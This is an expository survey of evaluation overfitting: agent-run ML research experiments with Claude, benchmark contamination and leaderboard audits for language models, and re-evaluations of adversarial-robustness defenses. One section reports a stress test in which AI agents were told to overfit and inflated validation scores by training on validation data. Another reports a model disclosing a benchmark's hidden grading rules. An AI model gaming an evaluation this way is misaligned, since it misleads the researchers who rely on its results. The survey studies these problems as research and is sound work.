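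The experiment also ran only 30 random trials, far fewer than a research field makes over several years. A rerun with 100 trials and larger data splits for one MNIST-1D design gave similar results. Neither version covers search methods that use earlier scores to decide what to try next, or the accumulated choices of many research groups.

### Recipes in 32 tokens

AI agents that do machine-learning research use earlier scores at every step, so they are a more demanding test. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used them to examine an idea from Arora and Zhang (2021), who estimate overfitting by how much information it would take to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. If a few words are enough, the model can't contain much information about particular test examples.

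The union bound applies again, with the number of possible descriptions in place of the number of models. It holds however the developer chose among the descriptions, as long as the list of possible descriptions was fixed in advance.

Bertran and colleagues gave three jobs to copies of Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic. An "explorer" made up to several hundred attempts at changing training code and saw a validation score after each one. A "compressor" read the explorer's records and wrote the recipe in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A "reproducer" trained a model using only this recipe, the training data and some starter code. The eight tasks included image classification, language modeling and predicting people's income from census data.

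The explorers' validation scores stayed close to their scores on a separate holdout throughout, so there was little overfitting. Each time an explorer reached a new best score, the compressor wrote a recipe for that model. Reproducers with 32-token recipes matched the explorer at 38 of these 41 checkpoints, and the three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In another run, the explorer had developed a language model with about 30 non-default choices. Its performance held when the recipe was compressed to 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8, where the recipe no longer included the batch size and two details of the architecture.

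The definition of "matched" is generous, since a reproducer could fall short by up to 5% of the explorer's score. If the explorer reached 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a reproducer with 89.3% would count as a match despite making almost twice as many errors. On some tasks even an empty recipe would probably pass. In classifying the sentiment of film reviews, reproducers without any recipe averaged 91.1%, while the final accuracy in a related run was 94.3%, so a match would require only about 89.5%. The income task is similar. On an artificial gene-expression task, however, the empty recipe gave 61.8% and the final accuracy was about 75%, so the success of the short recipes there is real evidence.

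The formal guarantee is also weak. The bound treats every string of tokens as a possible recipe, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it is about 19 points for a 32-token recipe. Bertran and colleagues call the bound loose and use the token limit as a practical measure of complexity. The bound applies only to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

In a second experiment, the explorer received one bit per attempt instead of a score, indicating whether the new model was the best so far. This is a stricter version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder. On all eight tasks, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout as explorers with full scores, or slightly better. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, the theory guarantees margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, and the observed gaps of 0 to 1.9 points were within them.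 This result is stronger than the one about recipes because the guarantee covers the explorer's own models.

### Agents told to overfit

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They told explorers to maximize validation accuracy above all else and gave them the validation examples with their labels. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set (to 200 images for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels. The validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

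The agents did this mostly by training on the validation data, which the explorers in the main experiment couldn't do. Training on the data is different from adaptive overfitting through scores. The stress test also changed the instructions, the access to data and often the size of the validation set at once, so it doesn't show whether an agent with the same aggressive instructions but access only to scores would overfit.

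The test shows that short recipes can expose this kind of cheating. With 128-token recipes, reproducers failed to match the explorer at every one of the 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. A recipe can include the instruction "train on the validation set", but the reproducer doesn't have that set. The experiment counted only gaps above 10% as overfitting, so it doesn't show whether the method would catch an inflation of one or two points, which is the size that matters on most leaderboards.

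The agents' background knowledge is a harder problem for the explanation based on short descriptions. A recipe can be short because the reproducer already knows what terms such as "VGG-style" or "AdamW" mean and which settings usually go with them. Researchers developed much of this knowledge over years of testing on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and similar benchmarks. If the usual settings fit quirks of those test sets, both the explorer and the reproducer would benefit without needing a longer recipe. Unlike Arora and Zhang's imaginary expert, a language model trained on recent text has this knowledge. Claude may also have seen some of the validation data during training. Bertran and colleagues argue against this because the explorers improved gradually and very short recipes failed, but they accept that only datasets newer than the model could settle the question.

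## Audits of language-model benchmarks and leaderboards

Language models learn from internet text, which includes many published benchmarks and their answers. A model can therefore get an inflated score even if its developer never used the benchmark to make decisions about the model. Inflated scores can have at least three causes, each of which leaves different evidence, though people often call all of them "overfitting".

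Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It helps the model mainly on the leaked questions, and the clearest sign is that the model writes out test questions that were not in its prompt.

In best-of-many reporting, a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. The published model needn't be unusual. Evidence of the practice would be a record of all the versions tested, or a lower score when someone retests the same model on new data.

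Adaptive overfitting would cause a drop in scores on fresh questions even for models that were never trained on the old ones. Outsiders would need to know how often developers had consulted the benchmark to confirm adaptive overfitting, and they seldom have that information. A drop on fresh questions alone shows that a score was inflated but does not identify the cause.

### A private twin of a public arithmetic test

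GSM8K is a public collection of grade-school math problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems for a matching private test set, GSM1k. Earlier replications had likewise built new test sets for image classifiers.

Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and Zhang and colleagues discarded every problem on which the two answers differed. They also removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. This left 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems.

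Zhang and colleagues used human annotators to check the difficulty of their GSM1k problems. Annotators asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly all versions of Phi and Mistral did worse, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, hardly dropped. For a single model with 75% accuracy, chance alone can produce a gap of about 3.4 points between two tests of this size, so a consistent drop across a model family is better evidence of inflated scores than one model's result. Models with inflated scores could still do arithmetic;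 Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

A small drop doesn't prove that the training data were clean. If a model can solve 95% of the problems unaided, memorizing the answers can add at most 5 percentage points. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone.

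Zhang and colleagues also tested whether contamination explained the drops in accuracy on GSM1k. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it was trained on, so they measured the probability each model gave to the GSM8K test problems. The rank correlation between this probability and the drop was 0.36, which is fairly weak. (The paper's abstract gives the same number as $r^2$, which would imply a stronger relationship.) Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the test problems a relatively low probability. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed almost no drop. The researchers suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or picked the final version of a model by its benchmark scores, but GSM1k scores can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

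### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Its scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model $A$ beats model $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores. On the usual scale,

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 12 points means winning about 51.7% of the votes.

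Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants at once and could keep the scores of rejected ones private. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 such variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta released Llama 4 shortly afterwards.

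Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. Suppose a provider tests $N$ such variants, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of $\sigma$. On average, the highest score is too high by

$$c_N\,\sigma,\qquad c_N=N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For ten variants, $c_{10}$ is 1.54. With a standard error of 8 points, which is about what 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents would give, the best variant is expected to show about 12 points too many.

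| Equally good variants tested | Expected inflation of the best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 12.3 |
| 27 | 16.0 |
| 50 | 18.0 |

The first few variants inflate the score the most. Singh and colleagues recommend setting a public limit on variants, such as three at a time, and permanently publishing every score. That limit alone would still allow scores to be inflated by nearly 7 points.

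*The Leaderboard Illusion* also tested the strategy by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. The difference is noise, at only about 1.1 standard errors. But a provider allowed to publish the higher-scoring copy benefits from noise, so the objection doesn't answer the criticism.

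LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena replies that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14 points for 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, close to LMArena's figure. The simulated gains would require the variants' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, far more than voting noise produces.

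Variants can differ that much only if some really are better at winning votes, and then most of the gain is real. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the best measured score is on average $c_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ above the average variant, and the part due to luck is

$$c_N\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

With ten variants, $\tau=20$ and $\sigma=8$, the best measured score is 33 points above average, but only 4.6 of those points are luck. LMArena argues that it is good to help providers find their best model. But a competitor who may submit only one model doesn't get that help, and a model that wins votes on this site isn't necessarily better elsewhere.

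LMArena says any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that its policy has been public since March 2024. It publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. The programmer Simon Willison found this answer disappointing, because providers can see all the private scores before deciding which model to release.

If the site keeps the old votes in the average, an equal number of new votes cuts the inflation from 12 points to 6. Discarding the old votes would remove it at once. LMArena planned to label a score "provisional" until the released model had received another 2,000 votes, but only if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The score in the example would not get the label, because the provider tested exactly ten.

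Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the auditors worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models, and LMArena was defending its own site. Some of their figures are closer than the dispute suggests. LMArena disputes a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gives 40.9% for open models. The audit estimates that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7% of the data and fully open-source models another 8.9%, for a total of 38.6%.

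Access to the site's data can also help a provider. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. Still, the experiment shows that training on similar prompts can greatly raise a score without any leaked test question.

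### Base models that recite the test

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues looked directly for leaked questions. They tested base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Researchers usually evaluate a base model by showing it a few solved examples and a test question, then stopping it after the answer, but Qin and colleagues let the models keep writing.

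Some models continued with more questions from the same test set. A question counted as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the correct answer. The match had to be word for word, apart from capital letters and spacing, and questions already in the prompt didn't count. Such a match is stronger evidence of leakage than a high probability for the test text, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long question exactly without having seen it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced a programming problem with its original misspelling, "examble".

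Qin and colleagues tested four models on 20 benchmarks. They recalculated each score with every leaked question marked wrong and called the result the Anti-Hack score. The table shows the share of questions leaked on four of the benchmarks and the average score over all 20. HumanEval contains short programming problems, OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

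| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | GPQA leaked | Average score | Average Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, and Hy3 rose from third to first. Part of every model's loss is unrelated to leakage. The WinoGrande benchmark consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model that has seen one can easily write the other. Qin and colleagues say these matches aren't evidence of leakage, but still mark them as wrong answers. This lowers each model's average by about half a point, which is roughly a third of the loss for DeepSeek and Hy3.

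The Anti-Hack score also gives no credit for leaked questions, even those a model could have solved on its own. ERNIE's score on GSM8K falls from 91% to 17%, but only 20% of the questions could earn credit. Based on the published percentages, it answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. The difference is larger on GPQA, where ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked questions right and 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the full test, so ERNIE's lead seems to come entirely from leaked questions.

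If we leave out the leaked questions instead of marking them wrong, ERNIE still ranks first, with an average of about 84 over the 20 benchmarks. That average is probably too high, because a model may have trained on a question without reproducing it in this test. For example, HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval, and ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of them. Only 6.1% count as leaked in HumanEval+, because the model's solutions usually didn't match the reference solutions there. ERNIE's true average is probably between 69 and 84, a range that includes both first and last place.

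The leaks may also affect models that other people build. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) offers the model as a common starting point for further training and research. A researcher who trains it further and tests the result on GSM8K would start with a model that can already reproduce most of the test.

### Whether private test sets last longer

Keeping the questions private is the obvious remedy for contamination. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied whether it also keeps a benchmark useful for longer. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models. For the top score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$, their index is

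$$S=\exp(-R^2),\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}},$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is close to 1 when the top five scores differ by much less than the expected noise. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. But their sample had 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones. If private benchmarks saturate at the overall rate of 48%, there is about a 7% chance that none of the four would saturate. Even that result would have been weak evidence that privacy helps, so the study can't rule out a large benefit.

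Akhtar and colleagues name a benchmark's age and the size of its test set as the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size is partly built into their saturation index, since a larger test has a smaller standard error. The index calculates this error with $\sqrt n$ in place of the number of questions $n$, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. With the ordinary standard error for 500 questions, the index would be 0.14. When Akhtar and colleagues used the ordinary standard error for all 60 benchmarks, their order stayed similar, but only 18% remained in the same category of saturation.

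A benchmark can saturate even if its scores aren't inflated. A private test of easy questions will saturate once the best models can answer them all, though its scores may be accurate. Regular updates don't guarantee that a benchmark will keep distinguishing between models. LiveBench adds new questions to limit contamination, yet its top five models were within 1.1 points of each other, at about 79%.

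### What a hidden test set leaves open

A hidden test set keeps its questions and answers out of the text that developers collect from the web, which prevents the most common route to contamination. This protection lasts only while the questions stay hidden. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to the companies' servers. They believed the companies don't normally train on such data, but kept some problems in reserve in case the set leaked.

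Terminal-Bench gives AI agents computer tasks and grades them with tests that the agents can't access while they work, although the dataset is hosted online. One task requires a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When Qin and colleagues asked the language model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its response included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. In ordinary attempts, its output included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one task for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, so they are less certain than word-for-word matches.

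Keeping test questions secret does not prevent adaptive overfitting or stop developers from reporting only the best of many results. Both require only the scores, and a leaderboard with many criteria gives developers more scores to use. Limits on submissions, coarser feedback and a final test on unused questions address these problems directly.

Developers can also train for a hidden test without seeing it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the format and subjects that are popular on a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena. New prompts from the same users would have the same format and subjects, so detecting this overfitting would require testing the models on a different kind of task.

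Keeping test questions private also stops outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k when open models reached 95% on it, or by June 2025 at the latest. A fixed release date keeps the questions private while the scores still matter and lets others inspect the questions afterwards.

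## Re-evaluations of defenses against adversarial examples

A robustness score depends on how well someone searched for adversarial examples, so a better search may lower it even with the same model and images. Since 2018, researchers have repeated the search for dozens of published defenses of image classifiers and found that most of the scores they retested were much too high.

### The reported score is an upper bound

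Robust accuracy at a bound $\varepsilon$ is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted alteration:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\min_{\lVert x'-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i].$$

The accuracy left after an attack is only an upper limit on $R(\varepsilon)$, because no attack can try every permitted version of an image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and at the usual bound of 8/255 most of them can take 17 values, which allows about $10^{3780}$ versions.

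For some small networks, a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists one such network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so the true value must lie between the two. However, this network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and the large networks at the top of the leaderboard have no proven lower bound. Proofs also depend on software, and *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

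### A defense that rounds its inputs

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a defense rounds each one to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Tiny changes to a pixel almost never change its rounded value, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero. Projected gradient descent with default settings and no random start therefore returns the original image, and the measured robust accuracy equals the ordinary accuracy.

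Rounding pixel values to the nearest tenth removes the gradient but does not eliminate adversarial examples. It turns 0.44 into 0.4 and 0.46 into 0.5, so a change of 0.02 becomes a change of 0.1. If pixel values are spread evenly, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 (about 0.031) can raise 31% of the rounded values by 0.1. The average increase is $0.31\times0.1$, or 0.031 per pixel, the same as without rounding.

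Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, examined four successive versions of the code for Sabre, a defense that a leading security conference accepted in 2024. One version rounded its inputs to eight levels and kept 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the standard attack. When Carlini ignored the rounding while searching for adversarial examples and restored it for the final test, accuracy fell to 0%. The other versions had different bugs. In the last one, the attack raised accuracy to 100%, and reversing the attack's direction lowered accuracy to 4%, which is worse than guessing among ten classes.

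### Nine defenses from one conference

Gradient masking is a defense's tendency to make gradients uninformative, so that gradient-based tests fail although adversarial examples still exist. To find out how common it was, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the network's weights, and none offered a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each paper had set. (One of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples that its developers had not intended as a defense.)

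They distinguish three kinds of masking:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, as with rounding. A defense called thermometer encoding turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The re-evaluation found 30%.
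- **Stochastic gradients** come from defenses with a random step. One defense resized and padded every image at random, and its developers reported 32.8%. They had dismissed a test over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over such choices, and accuracy fell to 0%.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs a long chain of calculations. The gradient is a product of the slopes at every step, and fifty slopes of 0.5 multiply to less than $10^{-15}$. PixelDefend, which "cleans" an image with a generative model before classifying it, went from a claimed 46% to 9%.

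The two defenses without masking were adversarial training and a variant of it, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove either paper's claims. Adversarial training alone kept an accuracy of 47% under attack. Adding thermometer encoding had therefore made adversarial training less effective, because the network had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened.

An evaluator can often recognize masking without inventing a new attack, because it produces results that a working search could not. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

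- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger bound does not make the attack more successful.

In the paper that proposed thermometer encoding, adversarial examples made for a different network reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack reduced it only to 80%. The direct attack had more information, so its weaker result was a sign that it was not working well.

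### Thirteen defenses that had mostly tried harder

An adaptive attack is a robustness test designed for a specific defense. Almost no paper on defenses included one in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen of the newer defenses from major conferences and circumvented every one, even though almost all had been published with some adaptive evaluation. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

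One of the thirteen defenses used error-correcting codes. Several small networks each made a yes-or-no prediction about the image, each class had its own pattern of predictions, and the defense chose the class whose pattern was closest to the networks' predictions. Its paper reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. A bound of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. The paper plotted accuracy against the bound and took the falling curve as evidence against gradient masking, but the curve should have fallen to 10% or lower by 0.5.

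Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to numerical instability in the code, which squashed each network's output to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function and then took logarithms. The sigmoid of 20 differs from 1 by about two billionths, so a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds it to exactly 1 and calculates a slope of exactly 0. Projected gradient descent uses only the sign of the slope, so a tiny correct value would have been enough. When they removed these steps from the attack, accuracy fell below 20%, and some routine improvements brought it below 5%.

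The other case needed even less insight. A defense trained several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, and its paper reported 48% accuracy at a bound of 0.01. Nothing about this design should mask gradients. However, the paper had run its main attacks for only ten steps, each a tenth of the bound. Tramèr and colleagues started from the published code and model and made these changes one after another:

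| Change to the test | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None (published result) | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

The published results had contained a hint, because starting the search at a random point made the attack weaker, when it usually helps. Ten steps, each a tenth of the bound, can cover the distance from the original image to the edge of the permitted range. From a random starting point, the far edge may be up to twice as far away, which probably explains why the attack got weaker.

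Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defenses fail in general. One of the thirteen protected speech recognition rather than image classification. Some defenses kept part of their accuracy under attack. One that used adversarially trained detectors went from 55% to 37%, and the accuracy of another, which mixed each image with others, fell to roughly that of the underlying network. These lower figures are still upper bounds. But a successful attack is much easier to verify than a failed one, because it produces altered images that anyone can feed to the model.

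### Sanity checks for a robustness test

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues turned this kind of experience into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The table lists its main checks, with examples from Sabre and the thirteen defenses.

| Check | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| State the norm, the bound and what the attacker knows | Tests that don't match the claim. One paper measured changes by the largest pixel but included attacks that minimize a different norm. |
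| Report accuracy on unaltered images | Useless robustness. A model that always answers "cat" never changes its mind. |
| Plot accuracy against the bound | A stalled attack. Sabre's paper reported about 93% at a bound of 0.5. |
| Compare many-step with single-step attacks | A search that gets stuck. |
| Add an attack that uses no gradients and one that sees only the predicted label | Masked gradients. |
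| Try random noise of the permitted size | Instability. Noise and repeated attempts cut one defense's accuracy on digits below 50%, because its answers varied at random. |
| Run more steps and vary the settings | A search that stopped too early. |
| Remove components one at a time | A component that adds nothing. In one version of Sabre, rounding pixels to black or white accounted for all the robustness. |
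| Compare with earlier results | A faulty baseline. Sabre's paper gave adversarial training about 30% on MNIST, where others get about 90%. |
| Don't count similar attacks separately | A long list of attacks that all fail for the same reason. |

Some of these checks require almost no expertise. Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 the checklist and a picture of the Sabre paper, pointed it to particular passages, and asked what was wrong. GPT-4 identified two impossible results that the conference's reviewers had let through.

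People can fill in an evaluation checklist without testing anything. Carlini and colleagues call their items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following them blindly. Some ineffective defenses probably pass every check, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses, does not satisfy them all. A revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the checklist item by item. Several answers point to experiments, but under the threat model item it only states that the defense has no masked gradients, which the other checks are meant to test.

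### AutoAttack and the limits of a fixed suite

Many evaluations failed because of poor attack settings. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same configuration for every model, so users don't have to choose settings. Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients.

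The two gradient descent versions differ in the error they try to increase. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training error, which becomes flat when a model is extremely confident. The other uses the difference-of-logits ratio. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ are the three highest class scores, then

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

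For scores of 5, 3 and 1, where the first class is the correct one, the ratio is −0.5. If a defense multiplies all its scores by 100, the predictions and the ratio stay the same. But the cross-entropy and its gradient round to zero, so an attack that uses cross-entropy would stall.

Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if it survives all four of its attacks. If one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools images 31 to 70, each alone would leave an accuracy of 60%, but together they leave 30%. According to Talluri's summary, robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

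RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and accepts only certain defenses. Unless they come with a proof, they should have usable gradients, no randomness and no internal optimization loop. These three conditions match the three kinds of masking that Athalye and colleagues described. The restriction is sensible, because a fixed suite can't adapt to a defense that disables part of it. AutoAttack's good record comes from defenses that meet these conditions, so it may not carry over to other kinds.

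Even among accepted models, AutoAttack sometimes misses a lot. The leaderboard therefore has one column for AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy that anyone has found:

| Defense | Dataset | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% |

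AutoAttack can print a warning when its result looks unreliable. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench marks the neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All entries as potentially unreliable, but not MeanSparse. MeanSparse sets small variations inside the network to a constant, and an attack that accounted for this step was more effective against it than AutoAttack. MeanSparse would rank first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards if they used AutoAttack results alone, but it ranks second on both under the best known attack.

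The difference has already misled a careful user. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) compares all of RobustBench's models with ordinary classifiers and names MeanSparse the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. Bunzel took that figure from the AutoAttack column, although the next column has a lower one.

Sabre's developers made a more basic mistake by claiming robustness to adaptive attacks because AutoAttack had succeeded no more often than projected gradient descent. AutoAttack is the same for every defense, so it isn't adaptive, and Croce and Hein regard AutoAttack and adaptive tests as complementary. RobustBench invites adaptive evaluations for this reason and because developers may tune new defenses to AutoAttack, as they may to any fixed benchmark.

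### The same attack in different libraries

Even a well-chosen attack can be implemented incorrectly. Tramèr and colleagues found that one of the thirteen papers they re-evaluated used a custom version of projected gradient descent that left out the sign function. Each step was therefore proportional to the gradient, which can be as small as 0.00001 when the model is confident. This version succeeded on 8.5% of images with the usual loss function and on over 32% with another, although changing the loss function normally changes the success rate by only a few percentage points.

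In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured such differences systematically by running 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six popular libraries and the attacks' original code. Each implementation used its default settings and could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image.

Their score, called optimality, covers all bounds instead of a single one. For each implementation, they plot the accuracy it leaves against the bound and measure the area $A$ under the curve. A combination of the best result from any attack on each image gives the smallest area, $A^*$, and reaches zero accuracy at some bound $\varepsilon_0$. With $\rho$ for the accuracy on unaltered images,

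$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}.$$

An attack that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0%, and one that always matches the best result scores 100%. The table compares implementations of APGD, the improved gradient descent that AutoAttack uses.

| Dataset and norm | Implementation | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sum of changes | Original code | 90.9% |
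| CIFAR-10, sum of changes | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, largest change | Original code | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, largest change | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 77.5% |
| ImageNet, largest change | AdvLib | 97.0% |
| ImageNet, largest change | Original code | 39.1% |

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox starts the search from five random points by default, while the original code uses one. More starting points usually make an attack stronger, but here they used up the passes AttackBench permits before the search reached smaller bounds. Part of the gap therefore comes from that limit, and the gap might be smaller for someone who tests a single bound with plenty of computing time. On ImageNet, AdvLib's version was much better than the original, so using the original code doesn't guarantee a good test either. AdvLib's default error function is the difference-of-logits ratio,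 while the original code uses cross-entropy.

Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. A crash alerts the user to a problem, but a weak default setting produces a believable score that overstates the model's robustness. In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) caution against relying on off-the-shelf attacks without validating them, especially where a regulator will use the result. An easy first check is to run two libraries' versions of the same attack on one model.

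### Robust accuracy in 2026

As of April 2026, the best model on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a bound of 8/255.

| Model | Unaltered images | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

This is real progress. The top entry, like most others near it, builds on adversarial training, the approach that held up in 2018. Its developers used a much larger network and added 300 million synthetic images to the dataset's 50,000 training images.

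In July 2026, Bunzel noted that the newest model on RobustBench still dated from 2024. The leaderboard alone can't show whether progress has stopped or researchers have moved on to other problems.

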